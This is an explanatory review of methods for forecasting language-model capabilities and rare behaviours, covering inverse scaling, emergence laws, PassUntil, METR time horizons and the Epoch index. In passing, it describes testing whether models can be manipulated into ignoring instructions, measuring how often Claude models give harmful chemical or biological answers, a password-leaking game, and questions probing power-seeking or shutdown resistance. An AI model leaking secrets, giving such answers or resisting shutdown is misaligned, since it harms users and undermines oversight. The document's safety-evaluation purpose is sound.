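GPT-4 reversed the trend among earlier models on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so it was a bad bet even if the gambler won. The prompt begins with examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question breaks that pattern, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcome gets it wrong.

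Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI gives it as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. OpenAI does not report a numerical forecast for the task, but extending the earlier trend would have meant predicting that GPT-4 would do even worse.

Hindsight Neglect was one of 11 winning tasks in a contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe. They asked for tasks on which performance gets worse as models grow, and received 99 submissions. To rule out quirks of one model family, they also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Their analysis suggests four causes:

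- The model repeats memorised text when the prompt asks for something else, such as a famous quotation with a different ending.
- It imitates errors that are common in its training data, such as faulty logic.
- It solves an easier task that resembles the real one. When the researchers added "not" to ordinary questions, for example, a model could go wrong by answering the original question.
- It follows a misleading pattern in the examples, as in Hindsight Neglect.

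In such cases, getting better at predicting text can make a model more likely to choose the wrong answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that larger, more confident models may choose it more consistently.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell and then rose again when researchers tested larger models. This could happen if small models guess, medium-sized ones learn a misleading easier task and the largest learn the real one. When the prompt included one worked example, the downward trend became U-shaped or flat on every inverse-scaling task.

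Performance can also improve with scale at first and then decline, as it did in one of the contest's tasks, where models had to follow an initial instruction to ignore any later ones. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to be harder to manipulate.

Power laws and single S-shaped curves cannot change direction, so a forecast that uses either one will miss a reversal that begins in models larger than those used to fit the curve.

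### How often the fits hold

The contest selected for unusual tasks, so its results do not show how common such tasks are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling, including many widely used benchmarks. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe the trend. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or jumped.

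Lourie and colleagues classified trends in existing results and did not forecast new models, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues did better partly because they chose tests that were easier to predict. A developer worried about a particular dangerous capability has to forecast that capability, even if it is hard to predict.

Small changes in the setup can also alter a trend. Ten tasks appeared in two studies, and three of them showed clearly different trends between the two. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose smoothly as loss fell in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

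Changing the text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects. They think better methods may solve some of these problems, but for now they advise checking that a trend exists for each task and setup before extrapolating it.

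### Combining models from many developers

One developer rarely has more than a few comparable models, which makes it hard to tell a steep, smooth rise from a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pools results from 77 public models in 21 families, where a family is a set of similarly trained models of different sizes from one developer.

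Some families gain more from the same compute than others, so compute alone is a poor common scale. Ruan and colleagues therefore built one from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Three summary numbers captured about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. With a single summary number S for simplicity, their method uses two equations for a model m in family f:

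S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

ln(E_m / (1 − E_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

C_m is the model's training compute and E_m is its error rate on the task of interest. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, while β and α are the same for all. Suppose S equals log₁₀ C − 22 in one family and log₁₀ C − 21.7 in another. A model in the second family then needs half as much compute to reach the same S as a model in the first, and the method predicts the same error rate for both.

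In most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the method predicted the rise better than compute did. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions remained accurate, which is better evidence than the original test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

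The method is seriously limited as an early warning because it needs the new model's own benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues used data from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks, but they also used GPT-4's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Such predictions can help a developer decide which expensive safety tests to run on a finished model. To forecast a model's performance before training it, the developer would have to predict S from compute, using values of θ_f and ν_f from smaller models in the same family.

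### Do the limits stay stable over time?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the best score a developer can reasonably expect from a given amount of compute. They used results from several thousand open models, including many that developers had fine-tuned after the main training run. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the models:

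q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), where z = log₁₀ C and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

In this formula, L is the height of the curve, not the loss. The researchers call the curve a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% for following instructions and 54% for difficult mathematics problems.

They divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, because if only 96% of new models fall below the curve, twice as many exceed it as expected. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that didn't depend on compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately.

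The test also provides little evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered. It shows how well the curve held for new models within that range. Three of the four periods lasted only about three months each. The researchers later checked about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, and the curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks.

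The main exception was mathematics, where new models kept exceeding the old boundary. In a separate analysis by number of parameters, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on the difficult mathematics problems rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. Some of this rise may come from more training text, since the analysis did not hold compute fixed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new type of training could raise the boundary without any increase in compute. Researchers would notice and fit a new curve only after too many new models had exceeded the old one, so the more capable models would already exist by then.

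### When the training method changes

The reasoning models of early 2025 show how a forecasting method can fail after such a change. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and mathematical ability rose sharply when they arrived. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether a method calibrated on models from one half-year can predict the abilities of models from the next.

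For each half-year, the researchers identified the questions that all three of the best earlier models had answered correctly. They gave a language model pairs of correct solutions to these easy questions and asked it to judge which showed more ability. They then used the earlier models as a reference to convert these judgements into a prediction of each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions.

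For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's average squared error was 0.26 on the study's ability scale, compared with 1.37 when assuming that every new model was only as good as the average earlier one. When the researchers applied the method to mathematics in early 2025, the error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. In the simplest version of such a scale, a gain of 2.5 units raises the chance of solving a problem from 20% to 75%.

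The error was high partly because the judge had to compare much longer solutions. When the researchers hid the reasoning text, the error fell to 3.37, still far above the figure for ordinary models. The size of the advance alone does not seem to fully explain the error either, because in their other tests the error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the best earlier one. The method was also unreliable in other periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten half-year tests, only one of which was the test on the early-2025 mathematics models.

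The judge underestimated the new models even though it had their finished solutions, which is more information than anyone has before training. An extrapolation from compute has a similar weakness. Its formula includes parameters, training text or compute, but not the training method. The method's effect is contained in the fitted constants, such as A and E in the loss formula or ν_f for a model family, which come from models trained the old way. A trend fitted under one training method therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a new one.

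A developer can get some warning by trying the new method on small models and refitting the trend before using the method on a large one. People outside the company can do this only if they know the method exists and can reproduce it.

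## Can a capability be predicted while every existing model still fails at it?

Suppose five models of increasing size score 24%, 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% on an exam with four options per question. Guessing gives 25%, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A sixth, larger model could score 25% or 60%, and these results would not help predict which. OpenAI's power law for programming problems had the same limit, because it worked only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally.

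Researchers have tried two ways to find a trend in the performance of models that fail at a task. They fine-tune the models on that task until some begin to succeed, or they sample so many answers that very rare successes show up.

### Fine-tuning weaker models on the task

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, by Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, uses checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers first tested the models few-shot, with a handful of solved examples in the prompt and no change to the parameters. The checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model scored at or close to chance on four benchmarks. After being fine-tuned on the same kind of question, some scored clearly above chance.

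The fine-tuned models followed the same pattern as the few-shot ones, flat at first and then rising, but the rise began in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it to weaker models still. Models of different sizes shifted by the same amount if they had the same training loss, so the researchers used loss to measure how capable a model was. They described the curve with a hinge:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

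L is the model's training loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins, called the point of emergence. If B is 25%, A is 100 percentage points per nat and E is 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores 25% and a model with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%.

The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D. The paper calls this relationship an emergence law:

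E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C differ between tasks. With invented values of 0.005, 2 and 1.75, and natural logarithms, the rise begins at a loss of 2.11 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 1.94 after fine-tuning on 500. To predict when ordinary prompting will work, the researchers extend the curve down to the number of examples in the prompt, which gives a loss of 1.76 for five examples. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.9 would therefore fail when prompted but show some ability after either amount of fine-tuning, and that ability makes the forecast possible.

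The researchers treated a prompt with five examples as if it were fine-tuning on five examples. This is a convention, but the forecasts hardly changed when they used other small numbers. Fine-tuning can raise a score without adding ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set gets 2.6% right. The researchers therefore let the floor of the curve differ between fine-tuned and prompted models.

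### How much notice the emergence law gives

For each benchmark, Snell and colleagues fitted the law using six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model, and used the two larger models to find the true point of emergence. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of that point. With all the checkpoints, the forecasts for all four benchmarks were successful.

They then removed the latest checkpoints one at a time to see how early a forecast could still succeed. The notice a forecast gives is the compute used to train the first model that shows the ability, divided by the compute used to train the best model in the forecast. Converting this ratio into time requires the growth rate of the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, reports fivefold growth a year for frontier language models on its *Trends in AI* dashboard. At that rate,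 compute quadruples in a little over ten months.

| Benchmark | Error with all checkpoints, in nats | Most notice, in compute | The same in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.041 | 4.3 times | 11 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.022 | 3.9 times | 10 |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 0.064 | 2.3 times | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 0.003 | 1.9 times | 5 |

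Epoch AI estimates that compute grows four- to sixfold a year (90% interval), so a forecast that reaches a fourfold increase in compute gives between 9 and 12 months' notice. The actual notice would be shorter, because the fine-tuning takes time and because better data or training methods can bring a model to the same loss with less compute. A developer may also raise compute tenfold in one step, in which case the forecast would be little help in predicting what the next model can do.

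Beyond these limits, the forecasts failed badly. On MMLU, the error stayed below 0.1 nats without the last two checkpoints, but rose to 0.66 without the last three and 2.3 without the last four. On CommonsenseQA, removing a single checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. The method's uncertainty estimate did not reveal this failure, as 95% of the plausible estimates it generated were wrong by more than 0.85 nats. On GSM8K, the notice of 3.9 times comes from a forecast that succeeded even though a slightly later one failed, a discrepancy the researchers attributed to noise.

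Even a forecast that counts as successful can be imprecise. The researchers also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The largest of these, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would emerge at a loss 0.15 nats lower, which they converted to a model size of about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). By that conversion, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted model size by a factor of between two and three, which is large for a method that can predict emergence at most about four times the compute ahead. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because that would require a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2, and Meta released none.

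Each OpenLLaMA model also comes from a single training run, so the stated uncertainty doesn't include differences between random seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned a simple repetition task, but at different points in training. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it.

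The best evidence that the method is useful comes from comparing two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version would gain ability on MMLU at a higher loss, measured on a common sample of web text. A developer could use such forecasts to choose between datasets before training a large model.

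It is not clear why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. Changing very few parameters worked about as well as changing all of them, while adjusting only the prompt had almost no effect. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that more training would have brought anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. The second possibility would be urgent for a dangerous capability, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could use that capability now. This is one reason developers include fine-tuning in some safety tests.

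### Counting very rare successes

A model that seems to fail completely at a task may succeed once in 10,000 tries. At that rate, a tester who samples 100 answers has a 99% chance of seeing no successes, while one who samples 30,000 can expect about three.

Three models with success rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would probably all score zero on the smaller test, even though each succeeds ten times as often as the one before. With enough samples, the tester can see the trend and extend it. But the estimates are rough, since three successes in 30,000 tries could come from a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000.

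Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, propose PassUntil, a procedure that draws more answers for harder questions. For each question, it draws and checks answers one at a time until r are correct, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn. The researchers set r to 1 or 2, and stopped at about 100,000 answers if the model kept failing. An easy question might take three answers and a hard one 40,000.

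With so few successes, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lucky early success raises it sharply. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate over many questions is about 9 in 10,000 when r is 1 and about 2 in 10,000 when r is 2. A larger r would reduce this error further but needs more samples.

To extend the trend, Hu and colleagues use a law of the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

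P(N) = exp(−c · N^(−α))

Here P is the success rate, and c and α are constants. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 tries and α is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies −ln P by 0.71, so the success rate rises to 0.03%, then 0.3%, then 1.7%. On a chart of ordinary test scores, the first three of these four models would look like failures.

The researchers trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the law to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this both for the average over each test and for each question separately. For questions too hard for the small models, the question-by-question version also used the loss on the correct answer. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a row of emojis.

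| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from test averages | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error given in the paper's abstract comes from the best of these eight forecasts. The other question-by-question forecasts missed by 2% to 19% of the actual value, and the forecasts from test averages missed by 9% to 21%. These are still good results for success rates so low that an ordinary test would barely detect them.

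But the forecasts extended only to a model 1.6 times as large as the largest one used for the fit. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so this target model needed about 2.6 times the compute. At Epoch AI's growth rate, that gives seven months of notice. The target model still failed on at least 94% of attempts, so the experiment did not test whether the law can predict a rise from near zero to reliable success.

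### When success rises faster than the law

Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate grew faster with model size than any curve of the law's form allows. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 tries, so there were too few data points to judge whether the law held.

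The researchers prove that if each step of a multi-step task follows the law, the success rate for the whole task grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. The rise can still look abrupt on an ordinary chart, but the number of steps doesn't explain the acceleration. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as models grow.

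An invented example shows how this would affect a forecast. Let N be a model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's size. A crude method succeeds with probability exp(−5·N^(−0.1)) and a better one with probability exp(−20·N^(−0.5)). The model's success rate is the higher of the two.

| Model size | Crude method | Better method | Forecast from the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | Almost 0 | – |
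| 10 | 1.9% | 0.2% | – |
| 100 | 4.3% | 14% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 53% | 8.2% |

At the first two sizes, the tester sees only the crude method, and the law fits it perfectly. The law predicts that the largest model will succeed 8% of the time, but it succeeds 53% of the time. More samples would not fix this error, which comes from the choice of curve. The evidence that this happens in real models is weak. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the five tasks better than the simple law, but it has more adjustable constants, and nobody looked for the mechanisms inside the models. Each task had only 20 questions.

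### Cheaper measurements and later uses

Sampling 100,000 answers to a question takes a lot of compute. When a question has one known answer, a developer can instead compute the probability the model gives to that exact text. Hu and colleagues object that this probability usually differs from the success rate, because many answers can be correct. For example, a working program can be written in many ways.

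Later work has nevertheless mostly used this approach, which takes less compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 different datasets. In the DataDecide work, continuous scores based on probabilities made results on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, more than 80% predictable from models with 0.01% of the target compute. The purpose was to choose between datasets, which is easier than predicting when a capability will appear, because the ranking can be right even if every predicted score is wrong. Another method, rBridge, weights a small model's loss using a frontier model's written reasoning. It therefore needs a model that can already reason about the task, which may not exist for a capability that has yet to appear.

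*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another option, proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results in small models correlate with an ability that appears later. But researchers can establish that correlation only by testing models that already have the ability.

These later surveys describe the emergence law as one approach among several. No one seems to have published a replication on newer models or tested the law on a dangerous capability. The evidence for its accuracy therefore still comes from four benchmarks and one model series.

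### Rare behaviour after release

A finished model can also do things after release that it never did in testing, because people use it far more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts such behaviour from a small set of test queries. The method covers the gap between testing a model and deploying it, with lead time measured in queries. It does not forecast the next model's capabilities.

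For each test query, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero for a query that the model refused when a tester tried it once. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. Suppose this probability is 0.0001% for the worst query in 100 and 0.01% for the worst in 1,000. The line then predicts 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

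An unwanted answer can also become likely across many queries that are each unlikely to produce it. If 100,000 people each send a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them gets the unwanted answer is 63%.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability that would occur among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with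 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but errors of this size matter when millions of people use a model.

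In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term from correct instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more often than not. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would do things such as seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

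### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

All these forecasts assume that the test queries resemble the later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why this assumption can fail even when both sets come from the same source. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would contain no such prompt 99% of the time, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from common kinds of prompt, and a line fitted through them gives no information about the rare kind.

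The test used real user prompts marked as toxic, and the unwanted behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their analysis divides the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that underestimates were less common than overestimates. A curved tail of scores can make it too high or too low. A missing kind of query makes it too low, and no forecasting method can fix this if the scores on common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

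Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, the fine-tuning cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2.

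The training has to include examples of the rare kind of query, so it does not protect against kinds that nobody has collected. The training can also make a forecast accurate by making the model worse. When the researchers removed the safeguard against this and kept the split fixed, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

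### Tasks with no examples, no check or no test

Fitting an emergence law requires solved examples, and even the smallest useful set often contains several hundred. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but experts would have to write them for a cyberattack on an unfamiliar system, and the models fine-tuned on them would themselves be dangerous. No such examples exist for problems that no person has solved. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents carry out.

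PassUntil doesn't need solved examples, but it needs an automatic way to check answers. A computer can test thousands of programs, but it can't determine whether thousands of laboratory protocols would work. The check also has to be almost perfect. If it wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000 and the model succeeds at the same rate, half of the recorded successes are false. Hu and colleagues had to remove films with titles such as "It" from their emoji test because a model could name them by accident.

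For the same reason, PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice exams. A tester would need about 70 million independent answers to distinguish a success rate of 25.01% from guessing at 25%. Fine-tuning works better there, as the MMLU results show. Sampling is also slow on long tasks. 30,000 one-hour attempts take more than three years of running time, though a developer with enough computers could run many at once.

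Both methods also miss any capability that nobody thought to look for, as do the forecasts of rare behaviour after release. A model may first use such a capability after release.

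## Did trends across released models give warning of the jumps of 2025 and 2026?

Most people outside frontier AI companies see only the models that are released. They can test each new model, plot the result against its release date and look for changes in the rate of progress. The two most influential series of this kind are the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the capability index from Epoch AI.

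### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

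P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 320 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 80-minute tasks, 50% of 320-minute tasks and 20% of 21-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR (2026) lists reading it as the time a model can work unattended among the common mistakes. A model also does not succeed half the time on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

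METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it can only start once it has the model. Each result therefore estimates current capabilities at best, so any advance warning has to come from the trend across models.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

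score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α_b is 0.1, two models with capabilities of 160 and 170 score 95% and 98% on a benchmark of difficulty 130, which barely separates them. On a benchmark of difficulty 165, they score 38% and 62%. Because the formula puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link those tests.

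A single overall score can hide a gain in one field. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### How many models it takes to see a change of pace

On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line. To look for a speed-up, an analyst can fit a line with one bend:

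log₂ h = a + b·t + c·max(t − τ, 0)

In this formula, t is the release date, b is the earlier pace in doublings per month, τ is the date of the bend, and c is the change of pace after it. If each model's measurement has a standard error of s doublings, the standard error of c is about s / √(Σ(tᵢ − τ)²), summed over the models released after the bend. Later models reduce this error more because the old and new trend lines are farther apart by then.

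Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four and a new leading model arrives every two months. Let s be half a doubling, which is roughly what METR's interval for a late-2025 model implies. The analyst raises an alarm when c is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the trend has not changed, 2.5% of tests will raise an alarm by chance.

| Models since the change | Months since the change | Chance of an alarm |
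|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16% |
| 3 | 6 | 36% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 89% |
| 6 | 12 | 98% |

After eight months, the horizon has quadrupled, and the analyst still has a one-in-three chance of having missed the change in pace. These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows exactly what the old pace was and when it changed. Trying many possible dates, or repeating the test after every release, produces more false alarms.

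A change in the test can also look like a change in the pace of progress. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. On the old suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211. This did not clearly show a speed-up, because the interval includes 196 days, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019. On the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, which excludes 196. METR had tested fewer models on the new suite, but the doubling times differed mainly because its estimates for individual models changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

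Time horizons may be measured on an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Steady improvement would therefore move a model's horizon through that range quickly, which would look like a sudden jump.

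This may explain part of the rise from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't explain the growth after that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months, and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost evenly over that part of the scale.

### When the speed-up of April 2024 became visible

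Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, so the earlier pace was about 8 points a year. The analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the change.

An analyst could have noticed the bend somewhat earlier. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. At the old pace of 8 points a year, the best model would have reached 140 by December 2024 and 145 by August 2025. Instead, OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. o1's two-point excess equals about three months of progress at the old pace, and a lucky choice of benchmarks could explain it. GPT-5's five-point excess is much harder to dismiss. An analyst using the index might therefore have suspected faster progress in early 2025 and claimed it fairly confidently in August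 2025, 16 months after the bend. Even this timeline is generous, since it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated later and starts the old trend from a single model.

Once the new pace was known, it predicted well. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's 150 gives 166 for September 2026, the same score Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra. A trend can thus miss a change of pace for more than a year and then predict the general level of the next models well, though not their specific abilities.

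Outsiders also lack data on the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and otherwise a steady pace. METR's study inside Anthropic included unreleased models, which made the speed-up clear.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a jump or the trend?

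Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR had put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and its January update gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With doubling time D, the prediction for Opus 4.6 is 320 · 2^(73/D) minutes:

- with D = 131 days, 471 minutes, or 7.8 hours;
- with D = 89 days, 565 minutes, or 9.4 hours.

METR measured about 12 hours. Taken at face value, this means the doubling time had dropped to 62 days. But Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The measurement could not distinguish a jump from the trend, because that interval includes both predictions and even 5.3 hours, which would mean no progress since Opus 4.5.

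The intervals exaggerate the doubt about whether one model is better than another. METR calculates them by resampling both tasks and attempts, so they show how much an estimate might change with a different set of tasks. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 faced largely the same tasks, and a set that makes one model's score too high will usually do the same to the other's. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* overlooks this when it treats the overlapping intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as proof that the test can't separate them. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors but that nobody could tell by how much.

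METR also corrected its calculations on 3 March 2026. A mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely, had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20% and affected older models less, so the error had also made the trend look steeper (METR, 2026). Joel Becker of METR told Lee that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, apparently the value before the correction. The drop from about 14.5 to 12 hours is almost as large as the gap between 12 hours and the faster prediction.

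The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 also predates the correction. If the true value was 20% lower, the predictions would fall to 6.3 and 7.5 hours. The result would then look more like a jump, but both predictions would still lie within the interval.

METR has used such trends to make safety judgements. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's November 2025 model, METR extrapolated capabilities to assess the risk from further development over the next six months, "absent a trend break". This condition is reasonable, but it means the assessment does not cover a sudden gain.

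### When tests run out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU exam in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Lee reports that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so 93% is close to the highest score a model can get by answering correctly.

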